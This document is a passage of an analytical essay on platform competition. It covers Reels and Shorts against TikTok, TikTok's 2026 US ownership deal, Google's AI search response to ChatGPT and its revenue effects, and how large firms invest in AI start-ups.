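TikTok's rise depended on an acquisition and heavy advertising as well as clever software. In 2017 ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a lip-syncing app already popular with American teenagers, for a reported price of up to $1 billion. It merged the app into TikTok in August 2018. It also reportedly spent close to $1 billion on advertising that year, much of it on Facebook and Instagram, so Facebook was in effect selling distribution to a future competitor. By September 2021 TikTok had more than a billion monthly users worldwide.

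### Reels and Shorts

Instagram launched Reels in the United States and dozens of other countries in August 2020, weeks after Facebook closed Lasso. YouTube began testing Shorts in India that September and brought it to the United States in March 2021. India had banned TikTok in June 2020, so both companies could offer short videos to a huge audience that had just lost access to it.

Two years after its launch inside Instagram, one of the most popular apps in the world, Reels was still far behind TikTok. In September 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that, according to internal documents, Instagram's users spent 17.6 million hours a day on Reels, while TikTok's users spent 197.8 million hours a day on TikTok. Nearly a third of the videos on Reels came from other apps, mostly TikTok. Meta said that the viewing figures were out of date and didn't cover the whole world, but those limitations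 probably don't explain an elevenfold gap.

Reels also reduced Meta's revenue at first. In October 2022 the company said it was losing more than $500 million a quarter because people were spending time on Reels instead of posts and stories, which carried more advertising. This is the replacement effect, and a firm that looked only at its next few quarters would have made Reels hard to find in the app. Meta promoted it anyway, presumably because many of those viewers would otherwise have gone to TikTok. Evidence in the Instagram case supports that concern, since it showed that people readily switched between TikTok and Meta's apps.

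Meta's patience with Reels paid off. Meta put the run rate of Reels, which is its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at $1 billion in July 2022 and $10 billion a year later. By October 2025 it was more than $50 billion.

| | Latest figures for use | Latest figures for revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Reels | Viewing time on Instagram up 10 percent in one quarter, early 2026 | Run rate above $50 billion, October 2025 |
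| Shorts | About 200 billion views a day; 10 million channels posting daily, March 2026 | Not published |
| TikTok | 200 million people in the United States, January 2026 | About $14 billion a year from American advertising, by analysts' estimates |

The revenue figure for Reels comes from Meta (2025) and covers both Facebook and Instagram. It equaled about a quarter of Meta's total revenue at the time. Without Reels, Meta would still have earned some of that money from ads next to whatever people watched instead. Meta's total revenue was 26 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (Meta, 2026), so Reels probably earns more now.

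Americans spent 30 percent more time watching Reels at the end of 2025 than a year before, MarketBeat reported. The increase in early 2026 came from better ranking, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Meta Platforms, Inc. Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. Instagram's distribution can hardly have changed much in those three months, so if that explanation is right, recommendation quality matters a great deal even for an app that almost everyone has.

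Miami Herald's *Google's CEO just dropped a wild new YouTube number* reports that Shorts get 200 billion views a day. The number is so high partly because, since March 2025, YouTube has counted a view whenever a Short starts to play or repeats, even if the viewer swipes it away at once. In 2023 YouTube said Shorts had two billion monthly viewers. If that many people watched every day, each would need to start 100 clips, which is possible in half an hour of quick swiping. Google used five-second visits as evidence that hardly anyone cared about Google+, but it counts even a one-second visit to a Short as a view.

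Revenue per hour is a better sign that Shorts has become a serious business. Google said on its *Q2 earnings call* in July 2025 that Shorts earned as much per hour watched in the United States as ordinary YouTube videos. By late 2025 Shorts earned more per hour, according to Creator Handbook. YouTube no longer has an obvious financial reason to limit Shorts, but a shift to Shorts can still hurt people who make longer videos. YouTube pays them 55 percent of the advertising revenue from ordinary videos. For Shorts, it first sets aside money for music, then pays them 45 percent of the creators' share.

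TikTok kept a large audience even after Reels and Shorts copied it. SiliconANGLE's *TikTok US is finally a done deal* (2026) reports that 200 million Americans and 7.5 million American businesses use the app. Forrester's *TikTok Seals The Deal With New US Joint Venture* reports that 67 percent of online 12- to 17-year-olds use TikTok every week.

### Who owns TikTok in the United States

The most serious threat to TikTok in America came from the government. Because of national security concerns, Congress passed a law in 2024 to ban the app unless ByteDance sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump kept postponing enforcement while his administration negotiated a sale.

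The deal closed on 22 January 2026. The American software company Oracle, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX together own 45 percent of a new joint venture, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). The new investors hold 50 percent in total, affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold 30.1 percent and ByteDance holds 19.9 percent, as Fortune (2025) reported before the closing. The law capped a Chinese owner's stake at 20 percent.

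ByteDance gave up less than you would expect from those percentages. The joint venture is responsible for American users' data, content moderation and the security of the recommendation software, but it licenses that software from ByteDance and retrains it on American data. Tech Brew (2026) reports that ByteDance keeps the advertising revenue. Some American employees also stayed with a separate company that ByteDance owns, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)*.

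This arrangement may explain the price. The deal valued the joint venture at about $14 billion, roughly one year of TikTok's American advertising revenue, a price Axios called extremely low. But if ByteDance keeps most of that revenue, the investors bought something worth much less than the whole American business.

Critics think the licence could still let the Chinese government manipulate what Americans see, according to Semafor's *TikTok’s deal to divest US operations fails to satisfy China hawks*. But the Justice Department said in July 2026 that the American app now "functions independently of ByteDance", according to MediaPost's *Federal Employees Can Download TikTok On Government Devices* (2026). In August the White House ended its ban on TikTok on federal devices, as PYMNTS's *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership* (2026) reported.

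Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt notes that users never had to move to a new app. This may have been the most commercially important part of the deal. If 200 million people had needed to download a replacement, each would have had a convenient moment to try Reels or Shorts instead.

### Does distribution decide?

Google+ disproves the simplest version of the claim. Google could put the service in front of hundreds of millions of people but couldn't give them a reason to stay. The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in 2006, when a link on Google's home page doubled Google Video's share of visits without reducing YouTube's.

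The contrast between Lasso and Reels is much better evidence for the claim. Meta copied TikTok twice, and the version inside Instagram succeeded where the separate app had failed. It isn't a clean experiment, because far more people knew and liked this kind of video by the time Reels launched in August 2020, and India's ban on TikTok gave Reels an unusual opportunity. Still, it's hard to imagine Lasso surviving the two weak years that Reels had, because people would have stopped opening it. Instagram's users kept coming back for other reasons, which gave Meta time to improve the recommendations.

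But a place inside a popular app doesn't guarantee success. Twitter added disappearing posts called Fleets in November 2020 and removed them nine months later. LinkedIn dropped its own version of stories after about a year. YouTube also copied Stories and dropped the feature in 2023, when Shorts was already enormous. Both features were inside the same app, so YouTube's distribution can't explain the difference. People came to YouTube to watch videos, and a short video fits that habit better than a creator's update that disappears after a few days.

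The successful copies could use something valuable already in the app. Instagram Stories could reach the followers people already had, while Reels and Shorts had professional creators and years of data on what each person liked to watch. When Google launched Google+ in 2011, it had plenty of users but no useful record of their friendships. Its reach in search is more promising for AI Mode, its conversational form of search, because people already go to Google to ask questions.

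Threads, Meta's copy of Twitter, shows that a successful copy can also be a separate app. Meta launched it in July 2023 and let people sign in with their Instagram accounts and follow the same people. By October 2025 it had more than 150 million daily users, according to Meta. Poke had also used an existing list of friends and failed, but its users could only contact people who had installed it, while Threads could show new users public posts from strangers. Threads was also lucky that many people were unhappy with Twitter under its new owner, Elon Musk, and were looking for an alternative.

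Even a successful copy may not defeat the original. Snapchat and TikTok both kept hundreds of millions of users, because people could try the copy without giving up the original. Such a copy can still be good enough if the incumbent mainly wants to keep its own users, as Meta did with Reels.

Firms can also anger their existing users by copying a rival too aggressively. In the summer of 2022 Instagram tested a full-screen design that looked like TikTok's and showed people more videos from strangers. Users complained that they could no longer find their friends' photos, and two of the most followed people on the app, Kim Kardashian and Kylie Jenner, joined in. Instagram withdrew the design within days and temporarily cut back its recommendations.

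## ChatGPT against Google Search, 2022 to 2026

Google lost to YouTube in online video, but YouTube was a start-up that took almost nothing from Google's search business. ChatGPT, a chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, was a greater threat because people could ask it things they would otherwise have typed into Google. Google was also unlikely to be able to buy OpenAI as it had bought YouTube, because Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI and the Justice Department was suing Google over its search monopoly. Google had to build a competing product, as it had tried with Google Video, and this time it did much better.

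### The chatbots Google kept to itself

The T in ChatGPT stands for transformer, a design for language software that Google researchers published in 2017. In January 2020 Google described a chatbot called Meena, and in May 2021 it demonstrated LaMDA, which held conversations as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. The public couldn't use either chatbot. LaMDA became famous in June 2022 because a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said he believed it was sentient. Google denied this and fired him. That August Google began letting small numbers of people try a restricted version of LaMDA.

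OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people signed up in five days. It couldn't look anything up online, and it was sometimes confidently wrong. Mollman (2022), in *ChatGPT gained 1 million users in under a week*, compared it with Google by asking both about Bakugan, a toy that his son wanted. Google showed advertisements, including one from Walmart for a $20 toy, and links meant for people who already knew what Bakugan was. ChatGPT explained it in one paragraph. Mollman preferred ChatGPT's answer, but it earned OpenAI no money, whereas Google could earn money from a click on Walmart's advertisement.

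Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day Microsoft announced a chatbot for Bing, built on OpenAI's technology. An early advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February. Microsoft's demonstration also contained mistakes, and within days Bing's chatbot had produced messages declaring love for a New York Times columnist. But Microsoft's shares hardly fell, since it had much less of a reputation in search to lose.

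Microsoft gained little from moving early. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said during the antitrust trial that autumn that Bing had about 3 percent of the search market, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Verge. Bing's chatbot at first required Microsoft's own browser, while people could go straight to ChatGPT.

Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, starting in the United States and Britain. In April it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and the London-based DeepMind, under DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. The combined laboratory produced Gemini, a family of AI models. Google released Gemini in December and renamed Bard after it in February 2024.

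Changes to search itself came more slowly. In May 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, AI-written summaries above the search results, for all its American users. One of the first summaries suggested putting glue in pizza sauce, and Google began showing them less often. AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions, opened to American users in May 2025 and to most of the world that October. In May 2026 Google combined the two features in its main search engine and enlarged the search box to fit longer questions, its first redesign of the box in 25 years.

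### Why Google didn't go first

Nick Fox, the executive in charge of Google's search products, said at an event for advertisers that same month that he had been surprised people liked ChatGPT even though it was slow and inaccurate. He didn't think Google should have rushed out a chatbot, because people expect Google to be right. Smith (2026), in *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine*, took this to mean that Google needed a competitor to go first and get people used to less reliable answers.

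Fox had an interest in making the delay sound principled, but Google's managers had given the same explanation before anyone knew how the contest would go. In December 2022 CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff that wrong answers put Google's reputation at greater risk than a small start-up's. The reaction to Bard's telescope mistake two months later supports his point. Google Video had a similar disadvantage against YouTube, because Google was a more attractive target for lawsuits.

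Others think Google was protecting its advertising. Each chatbot answer might replace a page of search results with advertisements on it, which would be an example of the replacement effect. Nadella told the Financial Times in February 2023 that profits from search were extra money for Microsoft, while Google had to defend all of its own. Smith writes that Google appeared for a moment in 2023 to be in "a classic innovator's dilemma" but calls that verdict premature, pointing to packed rooms of marketers and quarterly revenue of $110 billion. This evidence shows that Google's advertising business did well after 2023, but not whether anyone at Google was worried about it in 2021.

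The order in which Google released its products is a partial test. Google opened Bard, a separate site without advertisements, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, when chatbots still made many mistakes. It took 18 months from ChatGPT's release to show AI summaries to all its American searchers, and three and a half years to make AI Mode part of main search. In September 2025, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind posted that AI Mode would become the default way to search, then said two days later that he hadn't meant it would replace main search.

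Google may have chosen this order to protect its advertising, or only out of concern for accuracy, since a false answer at the top of its search results does more damage than one from an experimental chatbot.

Fox's surprise may be the most useful part of his account. If Google's managers didn't think people would want a slow and unreliable chatbot, they had little reason to release or fear one. The disruptive products Christensen described also looked inferior at first. But ChatGPT doesn't fit his theory perfectly, because it appealed to Google's own users rather than starting with a separate group.

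Viacom's lawsuit made public hundreds of internal messages about Google Video, but there is no similar record for LaMDA, so we have to guess how much each motive mattered. Google probably delayed before November 2022 mostly because it misjudged demand and worried about its reputation. Computing costs and advertising probably had more to do with how slowly it changed search afterwards.

### What an AI answer costs Google

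In February 2023 John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Google has since brought the cost down. AI Mode uses its Flash models, which are much cheaper to run than the most capable ones. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in his prepared remarks, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, that an AI Mode response cost less than at any time since launch. In *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?*, Battelle (2026) admitted that he had underestimated Google's engineers, having expected the expense to make AI search impossible for the company.

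Alphabet's capital spending on data centres and equipment reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, and the company spent $9.1 billion more cash than it took in, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026). Much of that equipment serves Google's cloud customers, whose payments more than doubled to $30.7 billion, so only part of the spending should be counted as a cost of AI search.

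AI answers also reduce clicks on search results. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of about 900 Americans in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits to a Google results page with an AI summary, and in 15 percent of visits to a page without one. Some of that difference would exist anyway, because Google shows summaries mostly for questions that a few sentences can answer. Fewer clicks mainly hurt the websites people would have visited, since Google loses money only when people stop clicking on advertisements.

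A long conversational answer may also leave less room for ads than a page of links. Many questions in AI Mode also come early in someone's research. A person asking whether heat pumps work in old houses may buy one later, but an installer will pay much less for that click than for a click from someone searching for "heat pump installer near me". Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, confirmed in October 2026 that AI Mode queries earn less than ordinary ones, though Google hasn't disclosed how much less.

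Suppose, with invented figures, that Google earns 5 cents from an ordinary search and 2 cents from a question in AI Mode. It starts with 100 ordinary searches. Then 10 of them move to AI Mode, and people ask another 20 questions there that they wouldn't have asked before.

| | Ordinary searches | AI Mode questions | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI Mode | 100 | 0 | $5.00 |
| With AI Mode | 90 | 30 | $5.10 |
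| Without AI Mode, if 10 searches move to ChatGPT | 90 | 0 | $4.50 |

Queries rise by 20 percent but revenue by only 2 percent, so revenue per query falls from 5 cents to 4.25. If each AI Mode answer costs half a cent more than an ordinary search, the 30 answers cost an extra 15 cents, and Google's profit falls even though its revenue grows.

Schindler said that most AI Mode queries are incremental, meaning people wouldn't otherwise have made them on Google. With these figures, Google loses 3 cents on each search that moves to AI Mode and earns 2 cents on each new query. For revenue to hold steady, at least 60 percent of the queries must therefore be new, not just a bare majority.

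The last row of the table shows why Google might still want AI Mode. If those 10 searches would otherwise have gone to ChatGPT, Google's choice is between $5.10 with AI Mode and $4.50 without it. Meta accepted lower earnings from Reels for the same reason, and Reels now brings in a lot of money.

AI Mode might improve in the same way. Its questions are about three times as long as ordinary searches, so they give advertisers more information. Fox described looking for a white, flat USB-A charger for his cats' water fountain. A general advertisement for chargers would have been useless to him. Google's auction favours advertisements that people are likely to click, so one for exactly the right charger could earn Google more than a vague one, even if fewer people see it.

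### Google's results in late 2026

Google's search revenue reached $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 percent more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said that the number of queries had grown at its fastest annual rate in five years. But revenue growth had slowed:

| Quarter | Growth in search revenue from a year earlier |
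|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 17 percent |
| First quarter of 2026 | 19 percent |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 17 percent |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12 percent |

The first two figures come from Pichai's *Q4 earnings call* and Pichai's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026).

When an analyst asked why faster query growth wasn't producing faster revenue growth, Schindler gave several reasons. Ehsan (2026) reported in *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search* that currency movements were the largest cause of the slowdown since the second quarter. The football World Cup had raised advertising in that quarter, and Asian retailers were spending less since the European Union had ended a customs exemption for cheap parcels. AI Mode's lower earnings came after these. Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, added that search revenue growth had begun to speed up in late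 2025, which made the comparison harder.

Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, argued that all of Google's reasons were temporary except one. The exception is most likely AI Mode, because people who get used to asking longer questions will probably keep doing so, while the effects of exchange rates and the World Cup will pass. Google would call the AI Mode reason temporary too, since it expects AI Mode's earnings to improve.

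Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 percent the next day, their worst day since the company went public in 2004. Rijo (2026), in *Is AI Mode doomed?*, put the loss in value at $482 billion. Investors were also reacting to the capital spending and to profits below expectations, so the fall doesn't measure how much they feared AI Mode.

*Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) notes that Pichai didn't say how fast queries had grown, so "fastest in five years" could mean 9 percent or 25 percent. The company's quarterly filing does give figures for advertising. Paid clicks rose 8 percent from a year earlier and the average price of a click rose 4 percent, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Multiplying 1.08 by 1.04 gives about 1.12, which matches the 12 percent growth in revenue.

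Over the first nine months of 2026, clicks rose 11 percent and prices rose the same 4 percent, so the slowdown came from clicks. If queries grew by more than 8 percent, which seems likely for a five-year high, the average query led to fewer paid clicks than a year before. AI Mode would have that effect, but Google's count also includes clicks on ads in Gmail, Maps and its app store, so it isn't an exact measure of paid clicks per query.

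Two days after the results, one user reported that the AI Mode button had vanished from the search bar in his browser, though he still had it on his other machines. Some news sites treated this as a retreat from AI Mode, even though Google had just brought AI Mode advertisements to 10 more countries and was introducing them in longer AI Mode conversations in the United States.

### Does ChatGPT have a fifth of Google's searches?

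On 2 November 2026 Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer work on ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT was receiving about one-fifth as many search-like queries as Google. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, found this surprising because Google says its search volume is at a record high. Both claims can be true if people are asking more questions than they used to.

Fry defined a search in two ways. The first definition covered any question for which ChatGPT looks something up on the web, and the second covered anything a person would once have taken to a search engine. Asking what "amortisation" means would count only under the second, since ChatGPT can answer without looking it up. The first also includes tasks, such as planning a lesson, for which ChatGPT sometimes searches the web but which few people would have taken to Google as a single search.

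Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google's*, points out that Fry gave no figure for Google, no time period and no region. The article cites two lower estimates from outside firms, 12 percent from Ahrefs in February 2026 and 7.5 percent from seoClarity. Ahrefs reached 12 percent by counting only the ChatGPT prompts that resembled searches. All 2.5 billion daily prompts would equal 18 percent of Google's roughly 13.7 billion daily searches.

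Those estimates are weaker evidence against Fry than they look, because the count of prompts dates from July 2025. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users that summer and 1.2 billion in autumn 2026. If search-like questions grew in line with users, 12 percent would have become about 20 percent, or somewhat less after allowing for Google's own growth. seoClarity's lower figure would have become about 13 percent. OpenAI's claim is probably at the high end, but even the lower figure would make ChatGPT several times larger than Bing, which probably supplies a large part of OpenAI's web results.

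According to the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb, 95 percent of ChatGPT's users also use Google (Southern, 2026, *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*). Other research in the article finds that people are making fewer searches and clicks. Both can be true because a person who used to make 100 Google searches a month, and now makes 80 and asks ChatGPT 40 questions, would still count as a user of both.

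This kind of overlap didn't protect Yahoo, because people who already used a competitor could easily shift more of their searches to it. The 95 percent overlap is reassuring for Google if people find ChatGPT useful only for things Google does badly, but worrying if they are gradually comparing the two on everything.

### Counting the users

| Service | Users | Period |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | a week |
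| Gemini app | 1 billion | a month |
| AI Mode | more than 1 billion | a month |

Monthly totals are always at least as large as weekly ones because they also count people who don't open the app every week. ChatGPT must therefore have more than 1.2 billion monthly users, which puts it ahead of either Google product. Battelle was comparing a monthly figure with a weekly one when he wrote in September that Google had "lapped" OpenAI by putting AI Mode in front of its searchers.

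AI Mode's user total also needs the same caution as Google's count of Google+ users, because some people may have tapped a button below a summary only once. Battelle's stronger evidence is that AI Mode queries were doubling every quarter, which one accidental tap per person couldn't produce for long.

The Gemini app is a better sign of demand because people have to choose to open it. It gained 350 million monthly users in a year (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Pichai said in July that its daily users had tripled in a year. Monthly users had roughly doubled over the same period, so the average user must have been opening it more often.

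OpenAI's growth is harder to follow. Fry said that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in the previous two months, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already given the higher figure on 29 September. Either the growth happened earlier than Fry suggested or the total had hardly changed for a month. In June, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was losing share to Gemini while keeping more than a billion monthly users. ChatGPT was still growing, but more slowly than the market.

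### OpenAI's flat revenue and its advertisements

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below its plan. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) attributes these figures to anonymous sources in the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI wouldn't tell Fortune how it calculates its run rate. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes it as subscription income plus a forecast of how much customers will use the products over a year.

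The flat figure follows growth of 50 percent between the second and third quarters. Landymore reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and has about $130 billion, enough for nearly three years at that pace. But little of this bears on search. The Journal's sources blamed a poorly received new model, and Forlini notes that Anthropic, a competing AI company, is especially strong with businesses. A company can switch its programmers from OpenAI to Anthropic without any of them going back to Google Search.

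OpenAI competes most directly with Google in advertising. It started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By 31 August, the advertisements had reached a run rate of $1 billion, with tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that, days earlier, advertising agencies had been complaining that the advertisements weren't working for them. Both can be true, because many companies will pay to try a new place to advertise before they know whether it sells anything.

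In early December Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave an annualized run rate of $3 billion for ChatGPT ads, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That figure is one day's sales, about $8.2 million on Cyber Monday, multiplied by 365. Cyber Monday is one of the busiest online shopping days of the year, so this method can overstate annual sales. Friar's other figure, $2 billion before the holidays, is much more useful.

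At $2 billion a year, ChatGPT's advertisements bring in about $5.5 million a day, while Google's search business brings in about $690 million a day. Based on Ahrefs' count of Google searches and Fry's figure of one-fifth as many for ChatGPT, Google earns about 5 cents per search and OpenAI about a fifth of a cent. This is partly because OpenAI had been selling advertisements for less than a year and shows them only to some of its users. Fry said the advertisements had not harmed how people use ChatGPT, and OpenAI has begun adding pictures of sponsored products.

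### Has Google caught up?

Most of the evidence from before October 2026 favours Google. It started behind OpenAI, but within four years it had competitive models, a chatbot with a billion monthly users and AI answers in the world's most popular search engine. Its search revenue kept growing throughout, even though many people had expected chatbots to destroy its advertising business. In the third quarter of 2026, search revenue was $6.8 billion higher than a year earlier. That increase is more than three times what ChatGPT's advertisements would earn in a full year at Friar's $2 billion rate.

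Google's revenue could be slow to fall as it loses users, though, because advertisers pay for only some searches. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 of every 100 Google searches earn money and the other 80, such as questions about history or grammar, earn nothing. If ChatGPT took 16 of those 80, Google would lose 16 percent of its searches and no revenue. Revenue would fall only once those users also started asking ChatGPT what to buy, such as which dishwasher to choose.

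Google's accounts can't rule out that ChatGPT is displacing some of its searches. Total queries are rising, but Google doesn't publish how many of them have commercial value, or how many more it would have received without ChatGPT. The slower growth in paid clicks could be an early sign of displacement, but it could also reflect a strong currency effect and a quarter without a World Cup, and one quarter isn't enough to separate these explanations. The next quarter may not help much either, since Ashkenazi expects the harder comparison with late 2025 to continue.

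Both sides may be partly right. Google has caught up in technology and in the number of people who see its AI answers, which is more than it achieved in video or social networking. But it did this by moving people to a type of search that earns less, and people who used to look things up almost only on Google now also use ChatGPT. Battelle credits Google with fitting AI into its existing business model, but wrote this six weeks before Google told investors how the new queries were affecting revenue growth.

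Website owners may have more reason to worry than Google does. Richard Kramer, an analyst quoted by Smith, said Google was reducing everyone to "raw data providers". Google says its AI features send billions of clicks to websites every week, and Fox argues that people will still want to read about other people's experience of a product. But AI answers depend on people writing those accounts, and fewer visits give them less reason to write.

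### What keeps people with one chatbot

Chatbots have hardly any of the network effects that made YouTube hard to challenge. ChatGPT doesn't give people better answers because their friends use it, and they lose no followers by trying Gemini. Shared conversations could add a weak network effect, and so could tools that outside developers build to work inside a chatbot, because developers have a reason to favour the largest chatbot. But developers can usually adapt a tool for several chatbots, and most people seem to use chatbots alone.

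Advertisers benefit when a chatbot gains users, but few users choose a chatbot for its advertisements. A larger audience does bring in more money, which pays for better models and a more generous free version, but Google already has this advantage of size.

Data may matter more, because when someone rephrases a question three times or abandons a conversation, the company learns something about its answers, much as a search engine learns from clicks. Allcott and colleagues found that extra click data improves an established search engine only slightly. If conversations work the same way, OpenAI and Google already have most of the benefit, since each has hundreds of millions of users. A lack of data would be a bigger problem for a new chatbot with ten thousand users.

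The clearest obstacle to switching chatbots is memory. A chatbot may have stored that its user is vegetarian, writes in British English and has a daughter preparing for a chemistry exam. A new chatbot lacks these details, so its answers will be worse for a while. The user can reduce the loss by asking the old chatbot for a list of what it remembers and pasting it into the new one, which takes a few minutes. Old conversations and half-finished projects are harder to move. The owner of a YouTube channel had no similar way to move its subscribers to another site.

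Google also has its own records of many people, in their email, calendars and years of searches. It is adding what it calls personal intelligence to search, and it could have a lot of information about a new Gemini user on the first day. That might make it easier for people to leave ChatGPT and harder for them to leave Google.

Habit probably matters at least as much as memory. Like the Google users in the Bing experiment, many people who open ChatGPT out of habit may never have given Gemini a fair trial, and it is just as likely that many habitual Gemini users have never given ChatGPT one. Google's distribution helps it here because people can use AI Mode without installing a new app. The court's ban on exclusive contracts for Gemini limits how Google can use that advantage, but it doesn't stop Google from promoting AI answers on its own pages.

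So far, users in this market seem able to switch easily. Gemini gained hundreds of millions of users after ChatGPT already had a huge lead, whereas Google Video never came close to catching YouTube. ChatGPT also passed a billion weekly users while Google was showing AI answers to nearly everyone who searched.

Agents could make it harder to switch chatbots. Google and OpenAI both want their products to book trips, buy things and handle email for people. Someone who has given a chatbot access to their bank card, calendar and work files, and has spent months correcting its mistakes, would have much more to set up again than someone who only asks it questions.

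## Why large firms invest in AI start-ups or hire their staff instead of buying them

Google paid a little over 1 percent of its own market value for YouTube. In late 2026, no large firm could buy a leading AI company for such a small share of its own value. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, 19 November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

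Google's parent, Alphabet, was worth about $3.3 trillion after its shares fell in October. Buying Anthropic would have cost about half of that, even without the premium sellers usually want. A deal as large relative to Alphabet's value as the YouTube purchase was to Google's would come to roughly $40 billion.

Google could once have afforded to buy Anthropic. When it first invested, in early 2023, it reportedly paid $300 million for about 10 percent of the company, which implies a value of around $3 billion. That was a smaller share of Alphabet's value than YouTube had been of Google's. But the Justice Department was already suing Google over search, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to run their own company. They still control Anthropic through a single special share, so nobody can buy it against their wishes. Its price has also risen. Investors valued it at $61.5 billion in March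 2025 and at $965 billion little more than a year later, according to Fortune (2026).

Google made an early AI purchase in 2014, when it bought DeepMind for a reported £400 million. It can still buy large companies that don't compete with it directly. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $32 billion for Wiz, a cloud security firm, but the deal took about a year to close, compared with five weeks for YouTube. An AI start-up could fall badly behind during a year of waiting for regulators. Large firms have therefore turned to minority stakes tied to cloud computing and to licence-and-hire deals instead of acquisitions.

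### How a stake tied to cloud computing works

AI companies need enormous numbers of servers, which cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out. The cloud provider buys shares in a start-up, which spends part of the money renting the provider's servers. The provider may also get the right to use the start-up's models or sell them to its customers.

Suppose a cloud provider invests $10 billion in a start-up, which spends $8 billion of it renting the provider's servers. If supplying those servers costs the provider $5 billion, it makes a $3 billion profit on them, and its shares in the start-up have in effect cost $7 billion. The discount disappears if another customer would have rented the same servers at the same price, which is likely when computing is scarce.

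Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. By the end of March 2026 it had paid in $11.8 billion of a promised $13 billion and held about 27 percent of the company, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026). From July to September 2026, OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue, according to Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026). Much of that isn't profit, because supplying the servers costs Microsoft a great deal. Still, it was about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue that quarter and more than the company made from search and advertising, which includes the search engine it built itself.

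The two companies have loosened their ties since then. Under terms that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, it can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but its licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's products will normally reach Microsoft's cloud first, but OpenAI can now sell all of them through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share until 2030, up to a limit. Quartz (2026) gives the rate as 20 percent. The licence still gives Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology, which is one of the main benefits of owning the company.

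Anthropic has two large cloud investors, which compete with each other:

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic at its stock market debut | 14.6 percent | 13.4 percent |
| Money invested | about $18 billion | about $33 billion |
| Value of the shares at the offer price | about $161 billion | about $147 billion |
| Least that Anthropic must spend on computing | $110 billion by April 2036 | $121.3 billion by July 2033 |

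These figures come from *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and most of them are originally from Anthropic's prospectus. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. Amazon also holds notes that it could exchange for more shares, but only while it owns no more than 12 percent of Anthropic. The exchange would raise its stake to 23.6 percent.

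Critics call such arrangements circular financing because an investor's money comes back to it as sales, which makes both companies look healthier. This is true of only part of the money. Anthropic has promised to pay Google nearly four times what Google invested, and Amazon about six times what Amazon invested, so most of the money will have to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

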